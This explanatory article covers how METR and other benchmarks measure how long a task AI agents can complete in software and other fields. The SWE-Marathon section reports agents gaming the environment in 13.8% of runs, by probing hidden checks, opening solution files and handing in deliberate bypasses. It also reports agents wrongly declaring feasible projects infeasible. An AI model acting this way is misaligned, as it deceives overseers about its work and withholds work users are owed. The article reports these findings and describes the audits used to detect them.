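# Why AI agents run longer on coding than on open-ended work

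## What the eight-hour and thirty-minute figures measure

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It uses a tool to take an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, then reads the result and chooses the next action. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work mainly on software. General-purpose agents do a mix of tasks involving web browsing, documents, spreadsheets and messages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Manus, which handles web searches, software development and online purchases.

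People often say that AI agents can work alone for about eight hours on coding and about thirty minutes on general work. The eight-hour figure dates from early 2026, and agents have since passed it on software benchmarks. People use the two figures for at least three different quantities, and a good part of the apparent gap depends on which one they mean.

### Task length, run time and unattended time

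A run is everything an agent does from the first instruction until the work stops. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools, memory and rules for when to continue, so the same model may stop after four minutes in one harness and carry on for hours in another.

Task length is how long a skilled human takes to do the task. Run time is how long the agent works, by the clock. Unattended time is how long it works before a human steps in. Suppose a developer gives an agent a job that would take her eight hours. She steps in after forty minutes to answer a question, and the agent finishes ninety minutes after it started. The task length is eight hours, the run time is ninety minutes, and the unattended time is forty minutes.

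An agent's run time on a task can differ greatly from the time a person would need. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, reports on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. This is largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and looking up less. METR gives no exact run times because they vary with the setup and the company serving the model. An agent can also spend hours retrying something that a person would finish in twenty minutes.

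Unattended time depends on the human as much as on the agent. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a developer has the agent run checks after every milestone and log its decisions, so the developer can leave for hours and still follow what happened. Without the checks and the log, the same developer would probably come back sooner. Most sessions are far shorter. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* puts the median Claude Code session at one minute and the 99th percentile at 27 minutes.

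The best-known figures in hours are task lengths. They come from METR's "time horizon", the task length at which an agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. In its FAQ, METR answers "No" to the question of whether this is the length of time that agents can act autonomously. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in a later note for METR that "Time horizon is not the length of time AIs can work independently". He describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. The misreading is still common. For example, Codesota, a site that tracks benchmarks, defines the term on its *Time Horizon* page as how long an agent can work before it needs human correction.

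### One agent, two horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that take a person from about a second to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking any of its functions. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task length. Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. The later version of the suite has 228 tasks. For 29% of these, the task length is an expert's estimate, not a measured human time, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

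METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of the task length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by b. The formula does not include the agent's own run time.

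To find the horizon at some other success rate, solve for t:

t = h × 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p))/b)

An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours (480 minutes) and a slope of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about 97 minutes. At 80% success, p/(1 − p) is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.386. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings of task length, which shortens the horizon by a factor of about 4.96. The same agent would succeed on about 92% of half-hour tasks, because they are four halvings below eight hours and the exponent is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

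So the same agent, on the same set of software tasks, can handle eight-hour tasks if the user accepts a 50% success rate, but only half-hour tasks if the user wants slightly more than 90%. Changing the required success rate can produce both figures without including any general work in the calculation.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on the slope of the success curve. A slope of 0.6 suits the models Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. With a flatter curve, an agent fails more often on short tasks and succeeds more often on very long ones. The table gives predicted success rates for an agent with an eight-hour 50% horizon.

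| Task length | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 69% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 40% |

Some measured results resemble the flatter column. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% on the same software tasks, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The two times differ by a factor of almost eleven, which implies a slope of about 0.4. OpenAI's internal figures also fall gently with task length. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents in October succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight.

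Bengio and colleagues report a similar pair of figures. The best systems they covered succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks of 25 minutes. In their summary for policymakers, they use the stricter 80% standard and say that coding agents can "reliably" complete some tasks of about half an hour, so the thirty-minute figure already referred to coding in early 2026.

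The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 may understate how well the model does on short tasks. The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately, and Kwa warns in his METR note that better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. The Decoder's reading, that Opus 4.5 mainly stands out on longer tasks, may still be right. The 50% figure is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. These are the numbers as first published, before METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements.

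Nguyen and Fithian found a further problem in this range. When they let a task's difficulty for AI systems depend more flexibly on how long it takes humans, the resulting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a two-minute task was on average almost as hard as a half-hour one. If success barely changes across that range, a little new data could greatly shift the point where it crosses 80%, so any precise figure near thirty minutes is less trustworthy. Requiring more reliability still shortens the horizon, as long as success falls with task length.

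An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still be reliable on some of them. METR looked at how an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who has learned which tasks the agent reliably completes can give it much longer work than the 80% horizon suggests.

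The figures also depend on which people are timed. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer 27 to 96 minutes. The sample was small and the ratio surely varies from project to project, but this is another way that eight hours and thirty minutes could describe the same ability.

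### Where the two figures come from

No single study appears to have measured the pair.

The eight-hour figure may come from METR's estimates in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 for its successor Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at half the Opus 4.6 figure, or around six hours. Eight hours is within the range of these estimates but matches none of them. It is also the length of a working day, which makes it a natural round number. METR uses an eight-hour horizon in its list of questions to explain why an agent with that horizon could not automate all jobs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published newer evaluations for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

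The eight-hour figure can also refer to run time. According to Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.1*, which the Chinese company released in April 2026, can work autonomously on a single task for up to eight hours. VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* repeated the figure. In one demonstration, the company asked the model to build a Linux-style desktop as a web application. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* describes an eight-hour loop in which the model reviewed its output after each round and decided what to add or improve. Those eight hours are elapsed time, during which a harness kept the work going. An agent with an eight-hour METR horizon, by contrast, might finish a task that takes a person eight hours in an hour or two. By the spring of 2026, "eight hours" was being used for coding agents in both senses.

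The thirty-minute figure has more possible sources. The 80% horizons of 25 and 27 minutes are obvious ones. The closest match in wording is a January 2026 essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *2026: This is AGI*, which tells company founders that their agents "can probably work reliably for ~30 minutes". The essay applies this figure to agents in general and cites no source for it. It also extends METR's trend of one doubling about every seven months to conclude that agents will reliably complete tasks of a full human day by 2028. That date fits a starting point of thirty minutes, because reaching eight hours would take four doublings, or 28 months, until the spring of 2028. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, agents would reach eight hours within 2026. The thirty minutes therefore looks like a task length at high reliability, taken from software benchmarks and reworded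 as working time.

In Sequoia's main example, an agent searches for a job candidate, checks talks and social media accounts, and drafts an email to the best prospect, all in 31 minutes. This is general work, and the 31 minutes is run time. The figure of "about thirty minutes on general work" could easily have come from session lengths like this one, or from those of early research agents. When OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025, it told users to expect a wait of 5 to 30 minutes. In both cases the agent stopped because it had finished the task, not because it had reached the limit of its ability.

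Codesota compares eight hours with thirty minutes to argue that an agent that works reliably for eight hours is worth far more than 16 times as much as one that does so for thirty minutes. It does not compare coding with other fields. Plausibly, both numbers began in or near software, and people later applied "thirty minutes" to general work because general-purpose agents happened to run for about that long, but this is a guess.

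### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Fields may still differ even when the figures measure the same quantity. Kwa writes in a METR note that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. However, separating checkable tasks from open-ended ones is more useful than the cruder split between coding and everything else.

A task is checkable if its result can be judged right or wrong quickly, automatically and at little expense. Fixing a bug that has a failing test is a clear example. The agent edits the code and runs the test, which passes or fails within seconds. The agent can repeat this as often as needed during the run, without asking anyone.

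A task is open-ended if part of its goal is unstated or its result needs human judgment. When a company plans to enter a new market, for example, its managers may not have decided whether they want quick revenue or a lasting presence. Sales figures will not arrive for a year or more, and competent people can disagree about whether the plan is good. Lee similarly contrasts benchmark tasks with workplaces, where goals change as people work and colleagues may dispute whether a finished job was done well.

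Software work can be open-ended, such as choosing how to organise a large program, and work outside software can be checkable, such as reconciling two ledgers to the cent. Many jobs are a mixture, such as adding a feature that must pass its tests and also make sense to the people who will maintain it.

METR's time horizon tasks are easy to check because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. The formula also requires a human completion time and a pass or fail result for every task. A market-entry plan has neither until someone decides how long such a plan should take and recruits people to judge it. METR has begun to try this with open-ended work. For its November 2026 update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI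 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

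## How long a software task agents can complete

### How METR takes a measurement

METR draws its time horizon tasks from three collections. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and SWAA supplies very short software tasks. Each task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already failed.

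METR's baseliners, the people it times, are contractors who work in these fields. They have about five years' experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task typically gets about four human attempts. According to *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blog post on METR's original paper, METR paid the baseliners extra for speed or success, and counted an attempt as failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached eight hours.

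METR first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, which its staff use to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a tool that does not respond. They then run the agent six times on every task in the main suite, with limits on time and tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

A program scores each run, and an agent can pass the program's check without doing what the check was meant to test. METR looks for this behavior, called reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then decide whether to change the score. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks per model, so some models never get a figure. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without one.

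### From five hours to a working week

Early in 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of those results, followed by two models that METR added later, Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
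| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

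The first five rows predate the March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's horizon is therefore best described as about five hours. When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

By the central estimates, the length of software tasks that agents can complete passed eight hours in February 2026, when METR published its figure for Opus 4.6 on the 20th. The interval for that model starts at about five hours, so Opus 4.6 may not have passed eight hours, but the result for Mythos Preview in May makes a date much later than the spring unlikely.

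Kinniment and colleagues needed longer tasks for the next measurement, which they published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that the new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It also reports that the same models did worse than people on the tasks that called for judgment.

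These numbers fit the earlier ones fairly well. At the new rate, the best models would go from 12 hours in February to a 40-hour week in August, an increase of about 1.7 doublings that would take a little over six months. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is also within the range METR had already found. In the enlarged suite, the horizon doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024. The seven-month doubling time that still appears in many articles describes the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

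Horizons grew faster in 2026 than even people close to the measurements expected. Early that year, when Opus 4.5 held the record, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks with a horizon half as long as her median, and the November results are at about her 80th percentile.

It is less clear whether agents have passed eight hours at 80% success. In earlier models, the 50% horizon was four to almost eleven times as long as the 80% horizon. If the same is true of a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon is between three and a half and ten hours.

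### Objections, and METR's replies

Much of the criticism concerns the small number of long tasks. The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. Lee explains that the problem is worst for the most capable models, because METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it cannot do to measure it. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks to set the upper end of its range. David Rein of METR wrote of that result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

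Adding tasks makes the estimates more precise, but it also shifts them for models that have not changed. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, while GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepted the shift in order to have a better suite. Some of the movement is noise. When METR ran the old tasks on different evaluation software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 122 minutes to 164, with wide, overlapping intervals.

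The choice of statistical method matters more as models fail fewer tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the example of a mistake, corrected in March, that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons more than those of earlier models.

METR responded to these problems mainly with the longer suite of November. The suite addresses the shortage of hard tasks but not the problem with human times, because the lengths of the new tasks are again mostly estimates. Cost is part of the reason, and it also seems hard to time people on a 40-hour task under rules that end an attempt after eight hours.

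*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how much errors in the human times affect METR's results. METR's analysis treats each task length as a known number, even when it comes from one or two successful attempts or from a guess. Accounting for this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. For example, if one person finishes in three hours and another gives up after seven, METR records three hours, although the task would take many professionals longer.

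A larger problem would arise if the baseliners as a group were unusually fast or slow. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 would shift the date when agents passed eight hours by a little over four months in either direction.

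ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias that would affect the trend. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than the times in METR's data, and the recent models' horizons would be too low relative to those of the early models.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group, mostly peers of its staff, on contrived tasks. He also argues that the resulting graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR concedes part of this, writing in its FAQ that its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need, since the people it timed were new to each project.

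That concession greatly affects the eight-hour figure. Given how much longer METR found contractors take than the maintainers of its own code, a job that fills a maintainer's eight-hour day would take a contractor between 40 and 144 hours. An agent would need a horizon of a full working week to reach even the easiest of these jobs. Witkin's stronger claim, that the benchmark reveals almost nothing, is harder to accept. On the same tasks, the horizon of a 2026 model is more than two hundred times that of a 2023 model, and none of the errors described above is nearly that large.

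In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% success threshold. He was responding to alarm over the Mythos Preview result, which some commentators took to mean that the model had become too capable for the test to measure. Marcus points out that this was true only at 50% success. The same tasks still left room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%, and reliability is what matters to most users.

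METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. Faulty tasks could also distort the result. If two tasks in a hundred had a broken scoring program, a perfect agent would score 98%. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same at higher levels. This answers the question about the trend, but Marcus is right that the headline figure is the wrong one for judging which jobs an agent can do today without supervision.

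### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis shows that doubling a task's length makes it harder by different amounts at different points on the scale, so a horizon that doubles at a steady rate may not mean steady progress.

They used METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula puts task length on a logarithmic scale and assumes a straight line from there to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a curve that can bend:

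log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task length. Each model has its own ability, α, but the slope β and the curve f are the same for all 26. The curve never falls, so longer tasks cannot be easier on average, but it can rise steeply at some task lengths and hardly at all at others. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to a version of METR's with the same slope for every model.

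Their fuller version uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each task has a hidden difficulty that depends on its length, the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and a remainder particular to that task. The researchers tested all the versions by fitting them on part of the data and predicting the rest, and their curves predicted better overall than the straight line.

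The curve is close to straight except for the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For an agent with a 30-minute horizon, METR's formula with a slope of 0.6 predicts success on about 88% of 3-minute tasks and 12% of 5-hour tasks. If the flat stretch is real, the agent's success rate on 3-minute tasks should be much closer to 50%.

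GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, a model from December 2024. Most of that tenfold gain fell on the flat stretch of the curve, so it probably involved less improvement than a later tenfold gain. The curve is nearly straight between thirty minutes and eight hours, so the four doublings in that range are real and roughly equal steps in difficulty, at least for software. The evidence is thinnest at the upper end of that range, where METR had few tasks and estimated most of the completion times.

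Nguyen and Fithian also give a reason to doubt the most extreme gaps between 50% and 80% success. METR's original method fits a separate slope to each model, which gave Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian gave all the models the same slope, as an earlier METR note had tried, the predictions improved on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope and METR's straight line, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model. The very large ratio for Opus 4.5 may therefore be partly due to chance.

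They do not dispute the exponential trend. Their fit does not use release dates, yet the horizons still grow exponentially when plotted against release date. They advise anyone who publishes a time horizon, particularly for longer tasks or a new field, to also publish a plot of task length against difficulty. Length predicts difficulty well on the whole in METR's software tasks, but no one can assume the same of legal work or sales without such a plot.

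### Benchmarks that test endurance

A time horizon does not show when in a run an agent goes wrong. Agents fail more often on long tasks, but this could be because mistakes accumulate or because long tasks contain harder steps from the start. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, argues that repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these explanations, while the horizon curves cannot. Other researchers have built benchmarks in which the main difficulty is keeping going over a long run.

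Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set agents 20 projects in *SWE-Marathon*, and estimate that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to translate Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, from the language Go into Rust. Others are to build a C compiler, an Excel-like spreadsheet or a working copy of the chat service Slack. Agents get 2 to 10 hours of clock time, depending on the project, so they have to work many times faster than an expert to finish.

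Most projects come with some visible tests that the agent can run any number of times. The final score depends on a stricter hidden set, which for Kubernetes has about 3,600 tests. Some projects are not scored on tests alone. For the Slack copy, a second AI agent also clicks through the finished product and judges whether the interface works. The project gets the lower of the test score and the second agent's score, so a perfect server with a broken interface fails.

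The team ran 13 combinations of model and harness, among them Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each had five attempts at each project, for 1,300 runs in total. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs. An average run used 27.2 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million.

The two results agree quite well. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 16 hours, about the most that METR could measure that spring. With a slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives it a 31% chance of success on a 40-hour task and about 6% on a 400-hour task. With the flatter slope of 0.4, the chances are 37% and 14%. A score below 30% is roughly what one would expect from such an agent on projects of this size, even before allowing for the time limits.

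The way the runs ended is more informative than the score. Desai and colleagues found that agents often failed because they checked their own work poorly, declared the project infeasible or stopped too early. In the last two cases the agent ended the run itself, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could have written the missing code. Each project came with a reference solution written by hand, so an agent that declared one infeasible was wrong about the project, though perhaps not about its own chances of completing it.

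In 13.8% of runs, agents also tried to exploit the environment or the checks. Before accepting a project, the team had set an agent to search for ways to pass it dishonestly, and revised any project where it found one. They then audited every run with the help of a language model, which gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Probing the hidden checks or opening a solution file scored about 0.3, and handing in work with a deliberate bypass scored 0.85 or more. The 13.8% figure includes all attempts, but the team counted a hack as successful only if the run also passed. A longer run gives an agent more time to find a weak check, so a long-task benchmark with careless scoring will overstate how much work agents can do.

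Training seems to improve persistence. *Marathoner* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, that was trained specifically for very long tasks. The model did better than Google's much more general Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Marathon and on FrontierSWE, another benchmark of multi-hour software work. Its developers used the same training for all five of their test benchmarks and did not tune the model to any one of them.

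*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a long series of small jobs, rather than one enormous job as SWE-Marathon does. This is closer to how many developers use agents, asking for a feature, then a change to it, then something related. The agent first writes a small web server that stores and returns two or three types of record. It then receives 100 change requests, one at a time. Each request contains five changes, such as renaming a field, adding a type of record or linking two types together. By the end, the program can reach 6,000 lines.

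After each request, an automatic test suite checks the whole server. In the strictest setting, the run ends as soon as any test fails. The score is the number of turns passed, including the initial build, so a perfect run scores 101. The instructions contain everything the agent needs to pass every test, and a program generates the requests and the tests, so vague wording or a mistaken human grader cannot explain a failure.

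The researchers tested seven open models in six harnesses across 20 series of requests. GLM-5, a large Chinese model, did best, averaging 6.2 turns in a simple harness called Mini-SWE, or the initial build and about five changes out of a hundred. Kimi K2.5 managed 3.8 turns at best, Devstral 2 managed 1.4, and Nemotron Super usually failed to produce a correct initial server.

These numbers are low partly because the rule is strict. In practice, a developer who found a misnamed field would ask the agent to fix it rather than abandon the project. When Sobal and colleagues passed the test results back to the agent and let it try again, the number of turns passed rose by up to 12 times. Most of the benefit came within the first three to five attempts at a request, and detailed error messages helped more than a bare pass or fail. The agents had a full command line throughout and could have written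 their own tests, so the experiment suggests the same weakness in self-checking that Desai and colleagues saw in much larger projects.

The harness made a large difference too. GLM-5 passed 6.2 turns in Mini-SWE but only 1.8 in OpenHands, with the same requests and no feedback in either. Across all the experiments, the stronger models did up to six times better in their best harness than in their worst, while the weaker ones did badly in every harness. The study included no closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best agents of the time would probably have lasted longer, though it is unclear by how much.

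A newer benchmark, *Multi-step SWE* (2026), combines the two designs. Each request is a substantial piece of engineering with a budget of several hours, and the agent has to build each step on the code it wrote earlier. The reference solutions run to tens of thousands of lines. An agent that passes an early step with badly organised code has to work with that code for the rest of the task, a difficulty that METR's self-contained tasks don't include.

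## How agents do outside software

The claim that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude comes largely from one METR study of July 2025. Models have changed a great deal since then, and some of the study's numbers are out of date. It is still useful because METR measured very different kinds of work on one scale.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* involved no new experiments. METR took nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and at least a rough record of how long the tasks take people. It fitted the same kind of success curve as in its software work, with an extra term for multiple-choice tests:

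p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here c is the chance of guessing right, which is a quarter for a question with four options and zero for a free answer. As before, h is the horizon, t is the task length and b is the slope.

METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope when a benchmark reported results for separate tasks or difficulty levels. Many benchmarks report only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both. For those, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce the reported score. For example, if every task in a benchmark takes two minutes and an agent solves 30% of them, the estimated horizon is about 45 seconds. When METR tested this method on its own tasks, the estimates were within a factor of two of the full method's and usually within 25%. METR warns that the errors can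 be large when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

Many of the human times were also rough estimates. Kwa timed himself on contest maths problems, getting 24 of 28 right. He based the times for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, on his own practice for job interviews. For OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations and raised those times by about 38%, because people had completed only 72% of the tasks.

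Science questions, contest mathematics and code all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld, where the agent sees screenshots, and WebArena, where it works through websites. For a software horizon of 100 minutes, that means 1 to 2.5 minutes. Computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the others but were about two years behind.

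Models handled graduate-level chemistry questions about as well as they handled code, so the divide was not between coding and everything else. In both cases, the model receives the whole problem as text and must reason to an answer. On OSWorld and WebArena, it must operate software and keep track of how it changes. Automatic checking does not offer a simple explanation for the divide, since programs also score the tasks on both of these computer-use benchmarks.

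Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months, compared with three for contest maths. METR used reports from Tesla owners and counted an hour of driving without the human taking over as success on an hour-long task. These drivers may switch the system on mainly where they expect it to work. METR also thought that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, so the slow growth may reflect Tesla's product more than self-driving in general.

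Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, had already warned against applying a time horizon measured in one field to another. He cites a similar calculation for chess, which would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, though nobody would have concluded that they could do a day's office work.

### Using a computer

The original OSWorld tasks are short. Ho gives a median human time of 112 seconds, and when he wrote in May 2025, the best system completed 42.5% of them. Agents have since come close to the maximum score on the benchmark. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers a revised version, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2%.

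*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks that are much longer than those in the original OSWorld. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim on an old-fashioned company website. It has to read the rules in a PDF, match receipts in an email account against bank charges, and find an employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user about it before submitting. A language model plays the user and answers using only the information the task designers gave it.

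A program checks the final state of the files and websites against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Language models grade the parts a program cannot, such as whether an email suits the occasion, and these parts make up about 12% of the total score. The strict result counts only tasks where everything is right, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original study, completed 20.6% of tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%. It cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take people 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer ones.

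METR's shortcut gives a rough horizon for Opus 4.8 from each version of the benchmark. The model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. If all those tasks took two minutes and the slope were 0.6, its horizon would be 13 minutes. With the same slope, treating every OSWorld 2.0 task as 1.6 hours long gives 20 minutes. A slope of 0.4 changes the two estimates to 33 minutes and 9 minutes. These estimates are crude, but all four are in the tens of minutes at most. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, already had a software horizon of about 12 hours, so the horizon for computer use still seems to have been dozens of times shorter than for software in the first half of 2026.

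Scores then rose quickly. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a partial score of 72.6% for that model on the tasks that work without internet access. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict, on modified tasks and grading. Taken at face value, 41.7% implies a horizon of a little over an hour. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a partial score of 89.3% on a successor, OSWorld 2.1. The strict score could be much lower, because a partial score is not the share of tasks the model finished.

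Agents have progressed further on web research. On BrowseComp, whose questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to verify, GPT-6 Astra scores 91.5%. Three other models in OpenAI's comparison score between 87% and 91%, so the benchmark can measure little further improvement. Finding a fact online is a very different task for an agent from filling in a web form, though both are called "browsing".

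### Office work

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) compares three benchmarks in which agents produce the kind of work an employee or freelancer would hand in.

| Benchmark | Work | Average human time | Scoring | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Documents and research in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare with a professional's work | 74% |
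| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI checks a list of facts | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance design, video, 3D models and similar | 29 hours | Experts compare with a professional's work | 4% |

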